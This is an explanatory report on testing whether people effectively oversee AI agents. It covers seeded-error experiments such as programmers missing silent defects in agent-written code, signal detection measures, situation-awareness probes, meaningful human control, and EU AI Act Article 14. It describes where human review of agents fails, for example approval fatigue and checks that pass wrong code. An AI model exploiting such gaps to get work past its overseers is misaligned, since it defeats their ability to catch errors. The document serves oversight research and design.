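One person's score is not very informative. If an accountant catches five of ten seeded errors, her true rate could be from about 19% to 81%. Testing ten accountants on four 40-row sheets each, with one seeded error per sheet, would give 40 chances to catch an error and 1,560 correct rows. If they caught half of the errors, the range would narrow to about 35% to 65%. They should work on copies of the sheets, with a dummy bank account.

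### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake and colleagues, comes close to this design. In its main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python did six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent edited the file directly when a participant requested a change. The participant could then read and edit the code, run it, question the agent, and run a set of automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before the participant could move on, but the researchers had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

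The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, failed the checks in another, and had a silent defect in the remaining one, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. One task was to add up members' charges and refunds, and the code with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

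Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each case:

| Stage | Cases that reached it | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Checked beyond the required checks | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 made only general checks, and 2 fixed the defect another way |
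| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 looked for a different problem |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 did not manage to correct it |

The 28 fixes are the 26 in the last row plus two made by another route. In only nine of the 43 failures, the participant had evidence of the defect but did not use it successfully. Far more often, the participant checked something that could not have revealed the problem. One participant ran the supplied tests and the required checks, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Others asked the agent to test its own code. Reminding these people to check the agent's work would probably have helped little, because most of them thought they were already checking it. The accountant would make the same mistake if she compared £4,810 with the order three times.

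Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely to check in the second round, but they recognised more of the defects. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and one participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions." Feedback about missed errors may therefore help users catch them, but practice could also explain the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

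A rough 95% interval for the overall rate is

0.394 ± 1.96 × √(0.394 × 0.606 / 71) = 0.394 ± 0.114

or 28% to 51%, which happen to be the rates in the two rounds. The formula treats the 71 cases as independent, although nearly everyone contributed two. This seems to matter little here. The results imply that six people fixed both of their silent defects, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed neither, about what one would expect from independent cases.

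The choice of defects matters much more. Nine of 12 people fixed the code that ignored refunds, but only one of 12 fixed the code that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. Piloting had not revealed this difference. A tester could therefore get almost any catch rate by choosing easier or harder errors, so readers learn very little from a company's reported rate unless the company also describes the errors.

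Skill at the task probably matters too. Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six people were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more alert afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect was in the very next task, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If the effect is real, the alertness from catching an agent's mistake can disappear after a single success. But the second group had only six people, and the two groups did not do the same mix of tasks. Overall, people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. The result justifies a larger experiment, but designers shouldn't rely on it yet.

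The experiment shows weak oversight, but not that the agent made it worse. No group wrote the code without the agent, and programmers working alone also get refunds and boundaries wrong. The test also made faults easier to catch in two ways. Four of the six tasks contained one, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious, and the agent acted only on request, so they always knew when there was something new to check.

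### Signs of attention

Seeding errors is a lot of work, so a company might prefer to monitor a measure that its software already records. Dissanayake and colleagues compared several such measures with whether people fixed the silent defects.

| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, first round (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence, second round (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
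| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of the time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| How thoroughly people said they had checked (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |

Confidence ratings were almost useless for identifying missed errors, since participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). Seeing their first-round results did not help them judge their own work more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found in their trace studies that confidence rose without any meaningful gain in accuracy.

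People who spent longer on the task did succeed more often, as did people who paused more while typing. People who stop typing may be reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong with it, so software that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could misjudge its most careful users. But finding the defect may itself account for some of the extra time, because the person then has to fix it and test the code again. A rule that everyone must spend ten minutes on each task would probably make people wait without checking the code more carefully.

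The question about thoroughness was more informative than the one about confidence, but only when the researchers compared answers from the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they fixed. Someone who always answers 5 is not necessarily more careful than someone who always answers 3, but a drop from a user's normal rating might be worth following up.

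Participants also wore glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. Across all participants, people moved their eyes less often in the tasks where they fixed the defect. Among the 16 people with one success and one failure, most of the differences in eye movement disappeared and one reversed. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successes from failures. The measures were averaged over whole tasks, which could hide short lapses, but these results don't support products that claim to detect inattention from a smartwatch.

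### Help that nobody requested

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in the work of an agent that starts by itself while its user is doing something else. The closest experiments involve suggestions and drafts.

For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a programming assistant that suggested a line of code whenever a student paused while typing. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as one that lowered a counter when the student needed to raise it. The 55 students didn't know this in advance, and a university ethics board had approved the deception. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73, on a scale from −1 to 1). Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to have fewer failures, but the correlation was weak (−0.26).

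The stronger correlation is less useful than it looks, because a student who accepts every suggestion necessarily accepts the wrong ones. An expert who accepts nearly all the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones would also have a high acceptance rate. A better measure would compare each student's acceptance rates for wrong and right suggestions.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors. At least 65% of the doctors missed each one, and only one doctor caught all four, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. In one draft, the AI mistook a child's signs of a dangerous diabetes complication for a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 doctors let the error through. The doctors were experts, but the draft read like reasonable advice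 about a stomach bug, so to catch the error they had to think of a diagnosis it didn't mention.

In both experiments, the error was in front of the person, since the student saw the suggestion at the cursor and the doctor had the draft open. Neither experiment measured how often people notice a change nineteen rows away in a sheet they are still working on. The accountant may catch fewer errors because she never looks at the changed row, or more because she has until Friday to check.

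A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same sheet, the same agent and the same seeded errors. In one group the agent would start by itself, and in the other it would make the same changes at the same moments after the user clicked a button. Any difference in the share of errors caught would then be due to who started the changes.

### Blindness and reluctance

Suppose the accountant catches 80% of the seeded errors in her first week and 50% in her fifth. She may have become worse at telling wrong changes from right ones, or she may tell them apart as well as ever but need to be surer before she objects. These problems have different remedies, and it's impossible to tell from the catch rate alone which one she needs.

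Signal detection theory separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each change gives the accountant some amount of evidence that the change is wrong. Wrong changes give more evidence on average, but some correct changes give more than some wrong ones. She objects whenever the evidence passes her threshold.

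Let H be the share of wrong changes she objects to, and F the share of correct changes she objects to, or her false alarms. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from wrong changes and the average from correct ones. Her criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means she tends not to object.

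| | Wrong changes she objects to | Correct changes she objects to | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Fifth week, if she has become blind to errors | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Fifth week, if she has become reluctant to object | 50% | 0.6% | 2.51 | 1.26 |

In the last row she misses as many errors as in the row above, but her d′ is still about 2.5 and she has almost stopped raising false alarms. This means she can still tell wrong changes from right ones but has raised her threshold for flagging a change.

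If she is reluctant to object, objecting should be easier. She could have a button that holds a payment without requiring an explanation, and a manager who doesn't complain when a held payment turns out to be correct. She should also know how often the agent is wrong. With the same knowledge and a lower threshold for objecting, she could again catch 80% of errors, with a 5% false alarm rate.

If she has trouble recognising the errors, urging her to be more suspicious works badly. With a d′ of 1.64, she would have to object to about 21% of the correct changes, or roughly eight rows in every sheet, to catch 80% of the errors. She needs better evidence, such as the delivery note beside the invoice, or practice in recognising which suppliers ship short.

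Reluctance can also be sensible. Suppose one change in 200 is wrong and a missed error costs £630. Over 1,000 changes, the lower threshold catches 1.5 more errors on average, which saves £945, but causes about 44 more false alarms. The lower threshold is therefore worth using if each false alarm costs less than about £21. If only one change in 1,000 is wrong, that limit falls to about £4.

The way an agent presents its work can change how much evidence people consider sufficient. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that an AI's recommendation shifts this threshold, while an AI that presents hypotheses leaves it about where it is without AI. This is a reason to prefer an agent that shows the evidence for both a typing error and a short delivery over one that recommends £4,810.

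The formulas assume that she considers every change, which is often false in a shared sheet. Suppose she never looks at half of the changes and judges the rest as well as she did in her first week. She then objects to 40% of the wrong changes and 2.5% of the correct ones, so her d′ is 1.71. She appears to have become worse at recognising errors, although her judgement is as good as before. More training on suppliers would not help her, but a clear list of changed rows might help a lot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly says that successful monitoring requires detecting the relevant cues, and it distinguishes monitoring from intervention. The tester should therefore record which changes she looked at and calculate d′ for those alone.

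Small tests can also give the wrong diagnosis. If the user raises no false alarms, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite, so researchers commonly replace 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of correct changes. Suppose she catches half the errors and raises no false alarms in two tests, one with 10 correct changes and one with 100. In the first, F becomes 5% and d′ is 1.64, so she looks blind to errors. In the second, F becomes 0.5% and d′ is 2.58, so she looks reluctant to object. The ten accountants' 1,560 correct rows would avoid this problem, because a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 78 objections and a rate of 0.6% about nine.

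### Rare errors and tests during real work

The share of errors in a test can also move the user's threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons in baggage or signs of disease in medical scans. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, and their threshold rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was very consistent.

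Searching an image is different from checking an invoice, but the same thing probably happens with any rare error. If half the changes in a test are wrong, the accountant will soon expect errors and object more readily than she does at work. Her score will overstate how well she protects the firm. One seeded error in a sheet of 40 is much more realistic, although it makes the test longer.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A tester should therefore not tell the accountant after each row whether they were right, unless the real product does.

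Airports already test people during real work. Software at many security checkpoints occasionally adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then immediately displays a message saying it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training. An invoice agent could similarly insert errors into the work its user checks, as long as the software removes every one before the payment run.

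Tests like these can also improve performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, where only one display in ten had a T. Some students got 50 extra displays scattered through the task, each with a T that the software pointed out after they answered. Others got the extra displays in one block in the middle of the task, and half of those displays had a T. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra displays, and raised hardly any false alarms.

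In a second experiment, the students looked for both T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that students looked more at items resembling the target they had practised on, rather than examining more of each display. If the tester seeds only swapped digits, the accountant may get better at finding them and still miss short deliveries. Her score would rise while the firm continued to overpay. The tester should therefore vary the errors and reserve some types for an occasional separate test.

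### Freezing the task

Seeded errors show whether the user caught a mistake, but not always what she knew about the task at the time. Testers can measure that by freezing the task and asking her questions, usually with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed. The tester freezes the task at random moments so that she can't prepare, and hides the screen while she answers. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a short guide to the method, explains that people questioned afterwards forget details, reconstruct what they must have known, and generalise too much.

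For the accountant, the questions should cover perceiving, understanding and anticipating:

- Which rows has the agent changed in the last ten minutes?
- Which of the changed amounts differ from what the supplier billed, and why?
- How much will Friday's payment run send to the supplier in row 31?

If she answers £4,180 to the last question while the sheet contains £4,810, she doesn't know about the change. If she answers £4,810 and thinks it is right, she has seen the change but misunderstood it. The agent also has to stop during the freeze, or she will return to a different sheet from the one she described.

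In two studies reported in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley found that stopping people mid-task did not disrupt their normal behaviour, which eases the concern that a stop might disturb the awareness being measured. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) reviewed 243 studies and found that SAGAT, which uses such stops, had 94% sensitivity to differences in awareness. A rival method that asks questions while the task continues had 64% sensitivity and interfered with people's work in 40% of the studies examined. The two methods predicted performance equally well. Critics object that SAGAT tests what people can remember and put into words, though Endsley found that it did not depend too heavily on memory. Endsley was evaluating her own method, so an independent review would carry more weight.

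For an agent's user, the questions may be a bigger problem than the interruption. Someone who has just explained why an amount differs from the supplier's bill will probably check the next amount more carefully. The tester should therefore use freezes and seeded errors in separate sessions, or at least seed no errors after the first freeze.

The two results are most useful together. An accountant who can't say which rows the agent changed needs to see its changes more clearly. If she can list them all and still lets £4,810 through, the tester should find out whether she lacked the delivery note or had doubts that she didn't act on.

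## Judging whether the user has meaningful control

An accountant's success at catching errors planted to test her doesn't show whether anyone has meaningful human control of the agent. She could catch every error and still not control the agent if payments go out despite her objections. The firm might also lose no money when she misses half the errors, because her manager has blocked the agent from paying for goods that have no delivery note.

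The idea of meaningful control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control over such weapons but had no detailed theory of what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) built one from philosophical work on free will and moral responsibility.

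They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person may be able to influence part of a process but not the part that matters most, or may lack the information to use that influence well. Their example is someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. An accountant who clicks "Pay £4,810" without seeing the delivery note is in a similar position.

### Tracking and tracing

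Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It must also be disposed to act differently if those reasons or facts were different, so doing the right thing once is not enough. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was only detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

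In the accountant's case, the relevant reason is that the firm should pay what it owes and no more. An agent that tracked this reason would pass both of these tests:

- If the whole order had arrived and the supplier had mistyped the bill, the agent would prepare £4,810.
- If part of the order was missing, the agent would prepare £4,180.

The agent in row 31 passes the first test but fails the second, because it checks only that the invoice matches the order, not that the goods arrived. In a month when every supplier delivers in full, all its payments could still be correct, just as the classifier correctly identified wolves when there was snow in the picture.

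The reasons can belong to a designer, a manager or a legislator as well as the user, so a person can have control without being present when the system acts. If the finance manager makes the agent hold every payment that lacks a delivery note, the payments respond to the manager's reasons even while the manager is on holiday. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A manager who deliberately has the agent underpay suppliers may be fully in control of the agent.

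Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects.

Knowledge of a system's limits and responsibility for its actions can easily end up with different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The invoice agent could have the same problem. Its developers may know that it ignores deliveries and assume that users check them, while the accountant accepts responsibility for the payments and assumes that the agent has checked the deliveries.

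Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, an accountant who switched off the approval prompts in March, knowing that the agent ignored deliveries, may be responsible for a payment in June that she never saw.

This account was meant for much higher stakes than a £630 overpayment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it from weapons to activities that put people's lives, physical integrity, freedom or privacy at risk. But they think how responsive a system must be depends on its context, so a firm could reasonably apply the same conditions to invoices and set a lower standard.

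### Four practical properties

The two conditions are still too abstract to design a system from. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) derives four properties from them that are more practical, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as examples.

| Property | What it could mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| People have defined where the system can and ought to operate, and it stays within those limits | It may fill in invoice numbers and draft payments, but not change what a supplier billed |
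| People and agent have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | The accountant knows that it doesn't check deliveries, and it treats her corrections as final |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | She has the delivery note, enough time to read it, and the power to hold a payment |
| Explicit links connect the agent's actions to decisions by people who know they are responsible | The record shows who allowed the agent to change amounts, and that person knew what this could lead to |

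The third property comes with a useful rule, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human–machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off on an AI's recommendations. The manager has full authority but little ability to use it well, because they don't take part in assessing the candidates.

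A person may also be able to spot errors but have little authority to change anything. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors had the expertise to judge its answers, but their feedback changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to establish how good the feedback was. Even after the researchers improved the interface, the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that the problem lay in the oversight itself and that a better interface could not solve it.

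The four properties came from discussions among researchers in several disciplines, so they are best treated as a guide to what an assessor should examine, not as evidence that an agent with all four would reduce overpayments.

### Three versions of the invoice agent

Suppose the agent takes 200 actions while working through a sheet of forty invoices, and the accountant has 20 minutes to oversee them.

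**The agent asks before every action, and she always approves.** She has six seconds for each prompt and probably uses less because of approval fatigue. No payment leaves without her click, but the firm would pay the same amounts if a script clicked "approve" for her, so her approvals do nothing to make the payments respond to what the firm owes. Tracing is also weak because, although she may know she will have to answer for the payments, she can't learn much about one in six seconds.

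An unbroken run of approvals doesn't by itself show whether a user has meaningful control, so an assessor has to find out what she does when the agent is wrong.

**The agent works freely in the sheet but drafts every payment for the user to review.** She now has 30 seconds for each of the forty payments, which may be enough to compare the amount with a delivery note. If she rejects wrong payments and approves correct ones, her decisions help make the payments match what the firm owes. She has more control over the money than before, although she gives only a fifth as many approvals.

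That result depends on what the drafts show and whether she reviews them one by one. Faas and colleagues point out that an overseer's judgement must be at least partly independent of the system. If everything she knows about a delivery comes from the agent's summary, she has nothing independent to check that summary against.

**The agent blends its movements with hers.** The agent responds constantly to how she moves the mouse, but it can learn little from that about why she moves it. This version may therefore not give her the most control, even though it might seem to. If a blended movement ends in a click on "approve", the bank's record doesn't show whether she or the agent chose it.

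Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider shared control promising for situations that change quickly and need a person to adapt or intervene. That is plausible for driving, where a person may feel the car drift and correct it at once, but shared control is poorly suited to payments because a single click can make one final. An agent that blends its own movements with the user's should record both inputs and stop blending before any click that commits the user to something.

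### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current as of July 27, 2026, shows no amendments to the article. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

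- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

The list covers noticing, judging, intervening and reversing, but it doesn't specify what share of errors people have to catch. Awareness is also a weak protection, because someone can know that people tend to rely on a system automatically and still approve £4,810. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules like these don't address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

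Whether an agent is found compliant will depend heavily on how regulators test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The agent that asks before every action could do well on a checklist, since it has prompts, explanations and a stop button, but it would do badly in an experiment that plants errors to see whether users catch them.

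Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which come in two groups. The first is AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is systems with specific uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

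None of these systems has to comply yet. The requirements were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the dates to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products.

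Systems already on the market by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes. A frequently updated desktop agent might not stay exempt for long, depending on which changes count as significant.

Article 14 would almost certainly not apply to an agent sold only for reconciling and paying suppliers' invoices, even in the EU. Paying suppliers is not an Annex III use, and according to the 2026 regulation, software intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function.

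A general-purpose desktop agent is harder to classify. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. On this reading, an agent marketed for any office task, including sorting job applications, could fall under Article 14 from December 2027. Even the final version of the guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

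If the firm uses an invoice agent that isn't high-risk to rank job applicants, it may change the agent's intended purpose and take on a provider's obligations itself. Using the agent to check customers' credit could also make it high-risk if those customers are individuals, since the list doesn't cover assessments of companies' creditworthiness.

### Objections to relying on the overseer

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People are often unable to do what the rules expect of them, yet their presence makes a flawed system look safe enough to use when the government should have fixed or rejected it. The agent that is always approved fits this description, because a manager could cite 200 approvals as proof that someone had checked its work.

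The Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has "no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" under Annex III, so a provider can't escape the rules just by adding an approval button. But a high-risk system could still pass with oversight that is documented but does little in practice. Green would make government agencies justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. This seems right, and it would suit companies too. The objection is therefore much weaker against rules that require test results than against rules that accept a checklist.

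Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, raised a different problem in 2019. She argued that the person nearest to an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact of a crash. If the firm overpays by £630, the record shows the accountant's click but not that she had six seconds and no delivery note.

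People usually reply that designers and deployers are responsible, because they decide what the user can see and do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree. They think users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, but that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users currently do almost all the work of oversight, and want deployers to provide training, rotate overseers and preserve their skills.

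It is fairer to consider what each party could have done about row 31 than to move all the responsibility to the developer. The developer can't know that a particular supplier often ships short, and the accountant might ignore a delivery note right in front of her.

| Party | What it could have done | When it bears responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Made the agent check deliveries, or made clear that it doesn't | It knew or should have known about the gap and left users to discover it |
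| The firm | Provided the delivery notes and enough time, or stopped the agent from changing amounts | It made her the overseer without giving her the means to oversee |
| The accountant | Compared the payment with the delivery | She had the note, the time and the authority, and knew that this check was her job |

More than one row can apply. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly suggests that accountability becomes clearer when people can show that they met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. These are moral judgements, and the law may divide responsibility differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise.

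When parties share responsibility, each may assume that another is handling the problem. The tracing condition reduces this risk by requiring one person to have both the understanding and the responsibility. The firm could name its finance manager, provided the manager knows what the agent doesn't check and has the power to restrict it.

Another reply is that people don't need to check everything they delegate. If the agent fills in a missing invoice number wrongly one time in 50, and each mistake costs £2 to sort out, a check saves at most 4p on average. Almost any check costs more than that, so the accountant is right to skip it. She remains responsible even so. In the theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, someone who knowingly decides something by tossing a coin is responsible for the result.

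This is a good argument as long as she has a reasonable idea of the error rate and the errors do little harm. She can estimate the rate by checking a small random sample. The harm is harder to judge, because a wrong invoice number may be trivial in the sheet but cause the firm to pay the same bill twice. It also matters who is harmed. The firm can accept a few £2 mistakes of its own, but a job applicant whom an unchecked agent wrongly rejects never agreed to that risk.

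### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can answer these questions from tests, records and short interviews, without relying on whether the user feels in control.

1. **Does the agent respond to the facts that matter?** Give it pairs of invoices that differ only in what arrived, and see whether it prepares different payments.
2. **Does the user's review change the outcome?** Plant errors and compare how often she rejects wrong payments and correct ones. If the two rates are the same, her review adds nothing.
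3. **Could she reach the right answer herself?** Give a competent colleague the same documents and the same amount of time.
4. **Can she stop the agent in time?** Count the actions it completes after she decides to stop it, and check that it doesn't resume by itself.
5. **What happens when she objects?** Follow her last ten objections to see whether the payment, the agent's later behaviour or the firm's rules changed.
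6. **Who knows what the agent doesn't check?** Ask the developer, the manager and the accountant separately, then ask each of them who answers for a mistake.
7. **Can the firm reconstruct a shared action?** Choose an old payment and use the records to find who or what set the amount, who allowed the agent to act, and what the person who approved it could see.
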